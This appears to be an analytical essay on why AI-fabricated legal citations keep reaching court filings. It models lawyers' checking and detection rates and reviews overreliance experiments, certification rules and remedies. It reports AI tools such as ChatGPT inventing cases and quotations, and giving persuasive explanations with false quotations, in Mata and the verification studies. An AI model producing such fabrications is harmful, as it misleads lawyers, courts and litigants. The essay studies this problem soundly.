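Participants had no source to look up, and Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids. They could still settle whether an answer was right by working it out. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Working this out takes reasoning ability, and people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers in the first experiment. Searching a decision for a quotation takes much less reasoning. Testing a holding is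 closer to the Wharton task, because the reader has to work out whether the conclusion follows. Shaw and Nave caution that their test captures one specific kind of thinking and that results from a controlled setting may not carry over to everyday use.

### Advice that participants could not verify

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each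 person did this twelve times.

In the laboratory, 135 participants reversed their judgment in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their initial answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67.3% of the disputed judgments, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A physically present robot had no more influence than a projected one, and making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

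The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's script described it as fallible. People still deferred to the robot, but they had some reason to. They were unsure of their own memory. Their initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100, and those who gave way had been less confident than those who held firm. They never learned which answers were right, so they could not easily discover that the robot was guessing. They also could not see the marked image again. The nearest legal equivalent would be a lawyer who has to judge from memory whether a quotation is accurate, without access to the court's decision.

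People can be more skeptical when the task gives them their own reasons to disagree. *Robots in the moral loop*, a later field study, gave participants a robot's advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the robot's advice blindly. However, this evidence comes from their written explanations, and few people would say they had obeyed blindly.

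The face experiment by Pearson and colleagues is better suited to testing whether AI has a special influence, because the researchers told some of the 295 participants that the advice came from humans and others that it came from AI. Half of the advice in each group was wrong. Participants agreed with the advice on an average of 48.4 of the 80 faces when they thought it came from AI and 46.9 when they thought it came from humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also about the same, at 66% and 67%.

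Participants in Pearson and colleagues' experiment seem to have followed good and bad advice about equally, so the effects on their accuracy roughly cancelled out. They agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of advice and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues concluded that participants used the advice strategically, but people who ignored it entirely would show a similar pattern. In an earlier study without advice, people classified such faces correctly about 67% of the time. At that rate, they would agree by coincidence with 26.8 of the correct pieces and 13.2 of the wrong ones. Above that baseline, the advice raised agreement by 3.5 faces when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong.

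People with more favorable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they thought the advice came from AI. The researchers found no such relationship in the group with human advice. Nightingale told Scientific American that the results suggested AI guidance has "a quite specific ability to engender biases". That is a strong claim to base on a correlation that appeared on only one of two attitude scales, in an experiment where people with AI advice did no worse overall. Participants could look at each face themselves but had no record that would prove whether it was real.

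### What people notice with a source in front of them

None of the experiments described here gave lawyers or law students a brief with planted false citations and access to the cited decisions. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) used legal material in *Law or Flaw*, but did not test whether people check AI output. They randomly gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI-generated summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. The students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully because it left out details and nuances. They did not also have the excerpt, so they could not compare the two and notice what was missing.

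The closest measurements of whether people notice AI errors come from outside law. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help and could look at other sources. One question depended on the size of a Go board, which ChatGPT got wrong. One participant first accepted ChatGPT's answer, then checked it, found the mistake and answered correctly.

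Participants checked sources in 30 instances, and in four of these their final answer still matched an incorrect one from ChatGPT. The 30 may include instances where ChatGPT was right, so four out of 30, or 13%, can't be taken as the failure rate. In another seven instances, participants checked sources and answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong. Across these two outcomes, people overcame the error in seven cases out of eleven, or 64%, but eleven cases are far too few for a reliable detection rate. Some of the sources were also poor, with links that did not open or pages that contained nothing relevant, whereas someone checking a quotation from a court decision can settle its wording by reading the right decision.

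*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested how well people judge whether claims are true or false, with some participants receiving passages retrieved by a search system. People with the passages did less well on claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, getting 54% right compared with a baseline of 49%. The researchers thought these claims might be harder to verify, and a retrieved passage may not settle a claim. Participants who saw ChatGPT's explanations often said they were convincing, especially when the explanations quoted the passages, even if the quotations were wrong. A brief with false quotations attributed to real decisions could persuade a reader in the same way.

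Looking something up may also make people more skeptical in general. In *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 people and an assistant that gave misinformation, participants who acted on an option to verify found the information less credible. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker result than if they had identified the false statement. A lawyer who becomes suspicious of a brief still has to find the citation that is wrong.

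Alimardani's marking of the Wollongong assignments comes closer to a cite-check than any of these experiments. He knew the subject, he knew the students had used AI, and he could open the sources. In LSJ he admits he at first overlooked several plausible inaccuracies. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its cited source, and he thinks he would probably have missed many of the problems if he had not been doing the study.

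His first reading looks like a skipped review by the test used for the court filings, because he had not yet made that systematic comparison. His later success suggests that an expert with enough time can find errors as subtle as a missing condition or an added date. It also shows how much work this can take when a source is long and the claim has no pinpoint page. A detection rate can't be calculated from his account, because he knows only about the errors he eventually found.

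## What each pattern implies about people's ability to check AI

Lawyers keep filing false citations, although they have a duty to check what they sign and have had more than three years to learn that AI tools invent authorities. In the cases with the fullest records, most of the lawyers had not checked, so the repeated filings are not good evidence that people are unable to check AI reliably.

The phrase "cannot reliably check" is ambiguous. It could mean that people overlook errors even with the source open in front of them, or that human review, as actually practiced, lets many errors through. If lawyers recognized every false citation they looked up but seldom looked one up, only the second meaning would be true.

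### The same survival rate from opposite causes

If c is the checking rate and d is the detection rate, the share of false citations that survives into filings is 1 − cd. For example, lawyers at one firm might check half of their AI-supplied citations and notice 98% of the false ones they check, while lawyers at another firm check 98% and notice half.

| Firm | c | d | Errors that survive | If lawyers checked everything | If they noticed every error they checked |
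|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often skips the check | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Often misses the error | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Each firm files 51% of the errors. An order to check every citation would eliminate nearly all of them at the firm that skips checks, but would barely reduce them at the firm that checks and misses errors.

The improvement to 0.02 assumes that detection stays at 98% when lawyers check twice as many citations, but it might fall. Lawyers who check selectively may pick the citations that look odd, as David Cooper seems to have done in Lexos, and errors in those may be the easiest to recognize. Checking more citations in the same number of hours also leaves less time for each. But even if detection fell to 80%, only 20% of errors would survive instead of 51%.

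A steady stream of false citations in court filings doesn't prove that lawyers rarely check citations or rarely recognize the false ones they check. If AI tools put 100,000 false citations into drafts, and lawyers checked 99% of them and recognized 99% of those they checked, they would still file 1,990. The number filed can also grow while both rates improve, because more lawyers are drafting with AI.

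### What a case of each kind can prove

A skipped review doesn't show whether people can detect fabricated citations. Peter LoDuca never looked up the cases cited in Mata, so his case doesn't show whether he would have recognized the fakes. A failed review shows that people sometimes miss that kind of error, but not how often. The reviewers in Concord missed a false title, but nobody has counted the false titles they caught in other filings, and more examples of failure wouldn't give a detection rate without that count.

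Partial checks and machine checks count against c because nobody compared the false element with its source, but they are still informative. Rob Wilder's statement that he had checked the cases but not the quotations shows what he thought a check involved. A lawyer's reliance on a second AI tool shows how much he trusts such tools.

Counting the patterns does not solve the problem either. If 90% of the recorded failures were skipped reviews, it might seem that people usually notice errors when they look. But the share of skipped reviews among all failures is

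(1 − c) / (1 − cd)

and many pairs of c and d give the same share. Setting it to 0.9 and solving for d gives d = (1 − (1 − c)/0.9) / c. The table applies this to 100 false citations in draft briefs.

| Checking rate | Never checked | Checked and missed | Filed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.6 | 55.6 | about 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 | 11.1 | about 0.99 |

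In every row, nine out of ten failures are skipped reviews, although people who check notice nothing in the top row and almost everything in the bottom one. The 90% figure rules out only checking rates below 0.1, which would make the share of skipped reviews higher. The figure is hypothetical because nobody has measured the real share.

The calculation assumes that errors from skipped and failed reviews are equally likely to be discovered, but an error that fooled a careful checker is more likely to fool the opponent. If errors from skipped reviews were three times as likely to be discovered, a recorded share of 90% for skipped reviews would correspond to a true share of 75%. At a checking rate of 0.5, the detection rate would then be 0.67 instead of 0.89.

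### Carelessness, failed processes and misplaced trust

Joe Patrice, a senior editor at Above the Law, has argued since Mata that the problem is human carelessness. In 2023 he called the case "a simple lawyering story" there. He faulted the lawyer for not reading the opinions, and compared this to pasting the first ten results of a database search into a brief. Patrice gave little weight to Schwartz's claim that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, because traditional searches also returned plenty of unsuitable cases and lawyers had always needed to read what they found. If Patrice is right, c is low because lawyers neglect a duty, and there is no particular reason to doubt d.

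A former clerk to a federal district judge supports this view in Open Legal Blog Archive. Before ChatGPT, the clerk used to read the cases cited in briefs and found that some had nothing to do with the argument, presumably because the lawyers had never read them. This is one person's recollection and not a count, but the clerk did check the cited cases against the briefs, which most sanctioned lawyers did not do.

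The clerk also recalls that this problem was rare at large firms and more common among lawyers with less institutional support. Solo and small firms also account for most of Pfefferkorn's cases for Stanford CIS, although her figures can't show that such firms check less often. If checking depends on having associates and research staff, carelessness only partly explains the problem.

In October 2025 Patrice questioned his own view in Above the Law's *Has AI Managed To Make Lawyers Even Dumber?*, which draws on the philosopher Paul Virilio's argument that speed changes the nature of an event. Lawyers may work out their argument while writing a brief. Patrice suggested that when software produces the draft in minutes, checking citations may feel like a tedious interruption, so lawyers do it halfheartedly or hand it to another bot.

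Patrice was particularly concerned about AI agents that complete several steps of a task on their own. A lawyer who questions a tool, checks the answer and refines the question can follow the work as it develops, but one who sees only the finished product has to reconstruct how the tool arrived at it. He compared seeing only the finished product to assigning a brief to junior colleagues, leaving for three weeks and first editing their draft six hours before the deadline.

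If Patrice is right, speed could reduce both rates. Handing the check to a bot lowers c, and a halfhearted comparison lowers d. A lawyer who did not do the research may also be worse at recognizing a misstated holding, because that requires knowing what question the court was answering. He offered no data, and left open whether AI was exposing careless lawyers or making more of them. The lawyers in Noland and Flycatcher said they had left checking to other AI tools, but neither case shows they would have checked by hand if they had written more slowly.

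By April 2026 Patrice had again blamed "a human failure to check their work". Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination* discusses Gutierrez, the case of the paralegal's misplaced quotations. After months of investigation, Judge Evelyn Padin found that nobody had used AI, but she wrote that this was not central to her decision because the signing lawyer had to ensure accuracy either way. The case doesn't answer Patrice's October question of whether AI makes lawyers skip the check more often.

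Ken Crutchfield's description of errors that "made it through a review process" points in the opposite direction, but an office can complete a review process without anyone opening an authority, as the five signers in Lexos did. If reviewers had compared these citations with their sources, c would be high, and so many surviving errors would mean that d was low. That would be strong evidence that people can't detect AI errors.

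Crutchfield's advice is more useful than his description. Calvert reports that Crutchfield recommends a complete review after all drafting and editing is done. Timing was the problem in Brooks, where a clerk checked the quotations before Claude rewrote them, and in Pennantia, where the brief went through more than eleven rounds of revision. A final review would raise c by ensuring that somebody checked the version that was filed.

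Scientific American attributes the cases to people trusting AI's answers even when they know it can be wrong. One of its examples is a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Ignorance of the risk can't explain the second set of citations, but misplaced trust, haste or indifference might, and the article doesn't establish which.

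Some lawyers in Johnson and Lacey did not know that a colleague had used AI, so trust in AI also can't explain why they didn't check the citations. A warning about AI would not have helped them unless they had also learned where the citations came from.

When people know they are using AI, however, their trust can offset some of its improvement in a way that simple carelessness would not. Scientific American suggests that people may check less as AI improves, and so miss the errors that remain. Suppose a tool's false citations fall from 100 per thousand to 20, while users who notice 90% of the errors they check reduce their checking from 80% of citations to 20%. The number of false citations filed would fall only from 28 per thousand to about 16, even though the tool produced one-fifth as many.

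### A safeguard that people predictably skip

The most serious objection to the carelessness view is that people's ability to detect errors doesn't matter if they predictably don't look. Judges rely on lawyers to keep false citations out of briefs, and when lawyers check half of their citations, at least half of the errors remain, however skilled the lawyers are. Calling the omission careless assigns blame but doesn't make the next lawyer look up the case. If many people skip the same tedious step under the same deadlines, anyone designing a review system should expect them to skip it.

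This objection is sound. It shows that review is a weak safeguard when it depends on each lawyer's diligence. It doesn't show that people are bad at recognizing AI errors, although false citations seem to suggest this. Patrice could accept the objection without giving up his view, because a lawyer can be at fault for something that everyone expected.

Its weak point is the word "predictably". The known cases leave out nearly every successful check, so even with a couple of thousand of them, lawyers could be skipping half of their checks or only a few percent. There is better evidence that skipping is routine in some offices. William Cranford and William Lunsford said it was normal to leave a partner's additions unchecked, and the two lawyers suspended in LNU admitted that they did not usually check their writers' citations. Counting on the lawyer's diligence would be unwise in offices like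 these. It is unknown whether most offices work this way.

### What certification rules require

Legislatures and courts have responded mainly by specifying what people certify when they sign a filing. The rules differ in ways that matter for skipped and failed review.

| Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 | What the signer certifies or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | In force since June 15, 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited |
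| Texas state courts | Preliminary approval only | Signer verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| California state courts | In force from January 1, 2027 | A responsible lawyer has personally verified every citation |
| Tenth Circuit | In force from January 1, 2027 | A human verified that authorities exist, quotations are accurate and each authority supports its point |
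| Fifth Circuit | Rejected in June 2024 | Filer used no generative AI, or a human reviewed and approved its output |

Florida's rule concerns whether cited authorities are accurate and doesn't specify how to check them. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced varying local AI certifications with one statewide statement for lawyers and people representing themselves. Signers vouch for their grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the new clause on authorities lacks that qualification. A lawyer who checked a quotation against its source and missed an error would therefore breach the rule, as would one who never checked.

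Texas' proposed rule focuses more on the act of checking. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would represent that they had reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy. The proposal covers fabricated holdings, but its official comment excludes disputes about how to interpret real authorities, which could leave room for argument about a holding that was overstated rather than invented. The court expected the change to take effect in October but had issued no final order by December 1, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026).

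California's rule began as SB 574, which the governor signed on September 30. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) reads it to mean that the responsible lawyer can't rely solely on someone else's check, even if the citation came from an associate or an old brief. That would rule out the "mutual understanding" in Johnson, under which whoever added an authority was supposed to have checked it. Arnold & Porter's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) adds that firms normally share responsibility for violations by their lawyers and staff, which gives managers a reason to find out whether anyone is checking citations.

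A late change to SB 574 may have weakened it. The amendment reproduced in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* has the phrase "personally read and verified", but the enacted text has only "personally verified". A lawyer might argue that finding a case on Westlaw, without reading it, was enough verification. The Ninth Circuit had been clearer in LNU, warning lawyers to read everything they cite, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026). SB 574 separately requires reasonable steps to verify AI output, and Mondaq suggests that this may include confirming that an authority supports the point.

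The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would go further on content by adding a comment to the rule on candor that requires lawyers to ensure that no cited authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The second round of public comment closed in August.

The Tenth Circuit's rule, the first of its kind in a federal appeals court (Keckley, 2026, *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules*), comes closest to describing a full cite-check. It requires a human to do the verifying, so running a brief through other AI platforms, as Amir Mostafavi did in Noland, would not satisfy it. Neither would checking the cases but not the quotations. Baker Botts notes that the September proposal covered only documents prepared with generative AI, while the final rule covers all filings. This improvement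 matters for lawyers who sign a colleague's draft without knowing whether the colleague used AI.

The Fifth Circuit decided it needed no new rule on AI use. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) quotes the proposed wording, which would have required a human to review all generated text for accuracy. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reports that many lawyers thought existing rules were enough. The court reminded lawyers that filings must be "carefully checked for truthfulness and accuracy".

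That reminder contained an incorrect citation. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* cited Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns forms for bankruptcy appeals. The court apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on discipline of lawyers. According to National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026), the error stayed on the court's website for more than two years. King & Spalding included the bankruptcy provision in its analysis, and a judge repeated the reference. There is no evidence that AI was involved, and the court has since corrected the notice. As with many of the sanction records, it is unclear whether the readers who repeated the error trusted the court and did not look up the rule, or looked it up and missed the mismatch.

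### Whether certification changes behavior

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could*, published in June 2026, argues that certifications add nothing to Rule 11. A certification won't deter a lawyer who is already violating Rule 11 by recklessly filing unverified citations, and the court discovers the breach only after the filing. Mata supports this argument, because LoDuca signed an affidavit about the cases under penalty of perjury without reading them.

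A later National Law Review article, *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026), is more hopeful. It argues that listing specific checks, which Rule 11 does not do, could help filers make those checks part of their work, though it calls the effect "unproven".

Both arguments may be right about different lawyers. A detailed rule could raise c among lawyers who think it is enough to confirm that a case exists or to ask a second AI tool. It would probably have less effect on someone like Matthew Reeves, who knew his firm's rules and ignored them, or Sandeep Seth, who said he had meant to check. No certification directly improves d, because signing a promise does not make a person better at recognizing a misstated holding.

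### Sanctions, attached copies, software and time

Other remedies also affect the two rates differently.

| Remedy | Effect on the checking rate | Effect on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Raise it if lawyers see a risk | Small, perhaps through closer attention |
| Attached copies of authorities | Raise it, mainly for whether cases exist | Small, by putting the source at hand |
| Lookup software | Uncertain, because people may check less themselves | Can raise it by marking suspicious passages |
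| More time | Raises it | Raises it, especially for holdings |

Sanctions have ranged from warnings to fines of nearly $60,000, according to National Law Review's June article. Patrice wrote in 2025 that neither lenient nor draconian sanctions seemed to make a difference. The growing number of cases doesn't prove that, because there might have been even more without sanctions. But a penalty deters only people who think they might incur it, and a lawyer who trusts the citations sees no risk. A lawyer who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5,000 fine stands to lose $5 on average by skipping several hours of checking, though possible removal from the case and damage to their reputation make the expected loss larger.

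Sanctions may also encourage litigants to choose the quickest check that seems to protect them. In Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue, a man representing himself cited real decisions but misdescribed them, in one instance stating the opposite of the actual outcome. Judge Nina Wang struck his objections and did not let him file corrected ones. National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* notes that a cursory check misses such errors and that only reading the opinion reveals them. A litigant who responded to the threat of sanctions by just looking up case numbers would still file a brief containing these errors.

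National Law Review's June article proposes a safeguard that depends less on lawyers' diligence. Filers would attach a copy of every cited case, and the court's electronic filing system would reject any citation without a matching copy. Most fakes would then never reach a judge. Lawyers would also have to download each decision, so they would at least have the text.

In Mata, the lawyers submitted ChatGPT's text for several nonexistent decisions, including Varghese, which contradicts the article's claim that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text. The filing system would need to compare the attached copies with an independent source, such as an official database. Even a matching copy doesn't prove that anyone has read it. Steven Feldman claimed to have downloaded every case in one brief to confirm the citations but not the substance. A filing system could catch many false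 quotations by searching the attached text for the quoted words, but a person would still need to read the cases to catch misstated holdings. For people without a legal database subscription, obtaining the copies could be the hardest part.

Software that looks up citations adds a check, but it could lead people to check less themselves. Suppose lawyers check half of their citations and notice 98% of the errors in those, so 51% of all errors survive. They then buy a lookup tool that catches 90% of invented cases, and cut their own checking to 20%. If the tool and the lawyers miss errors independently, only about 8% of invented cases survive. But the tool can't catch false quotations attributed to real cases, so the share of those that survive rises from 51% to 80%. The tool is safe only if it clearly shows what it did not check.

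More advanced software can direct people to the citations that most need checking. Demir adapted the CaseHOLD test, in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the holding that the opinion cites a case for. When Demir removed the right answer and offered "none of these", six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. Models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text did so 30% to 61% of the time. The most cautious of these also rejected 26% of the correct holdings.

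Wrong citations fell by half when one text-generating model's answer was accepted only if a probability model agreed with it. The disagreements were left for a person to review, which could help a lawyer spend limited time where errors are more likely. But the test does not compare a brief with a full opinion, and the lawyer still has to recognize the error when the software flags it.

More time is the only one of these remedies likely to raise both rates substantially. It lets a lawyer get to every citation and read enough of each decision to check the holding. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. More time does nothing for a lawyer who sees no need to check. Among lawyers who do check, it helps least with quotations, because a word search shows in seconds whether a quoted sentence is in the decision.

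AI could free up that time. If it saves six hours of drafting and a full check of the brief takes four, the lawyer still saves two hours. But Scientific American notes that warnings about accuracy compete with pressure at work to use AI to save time. If a firm expects the lawyer to save all six hours, there is no time left for the check.
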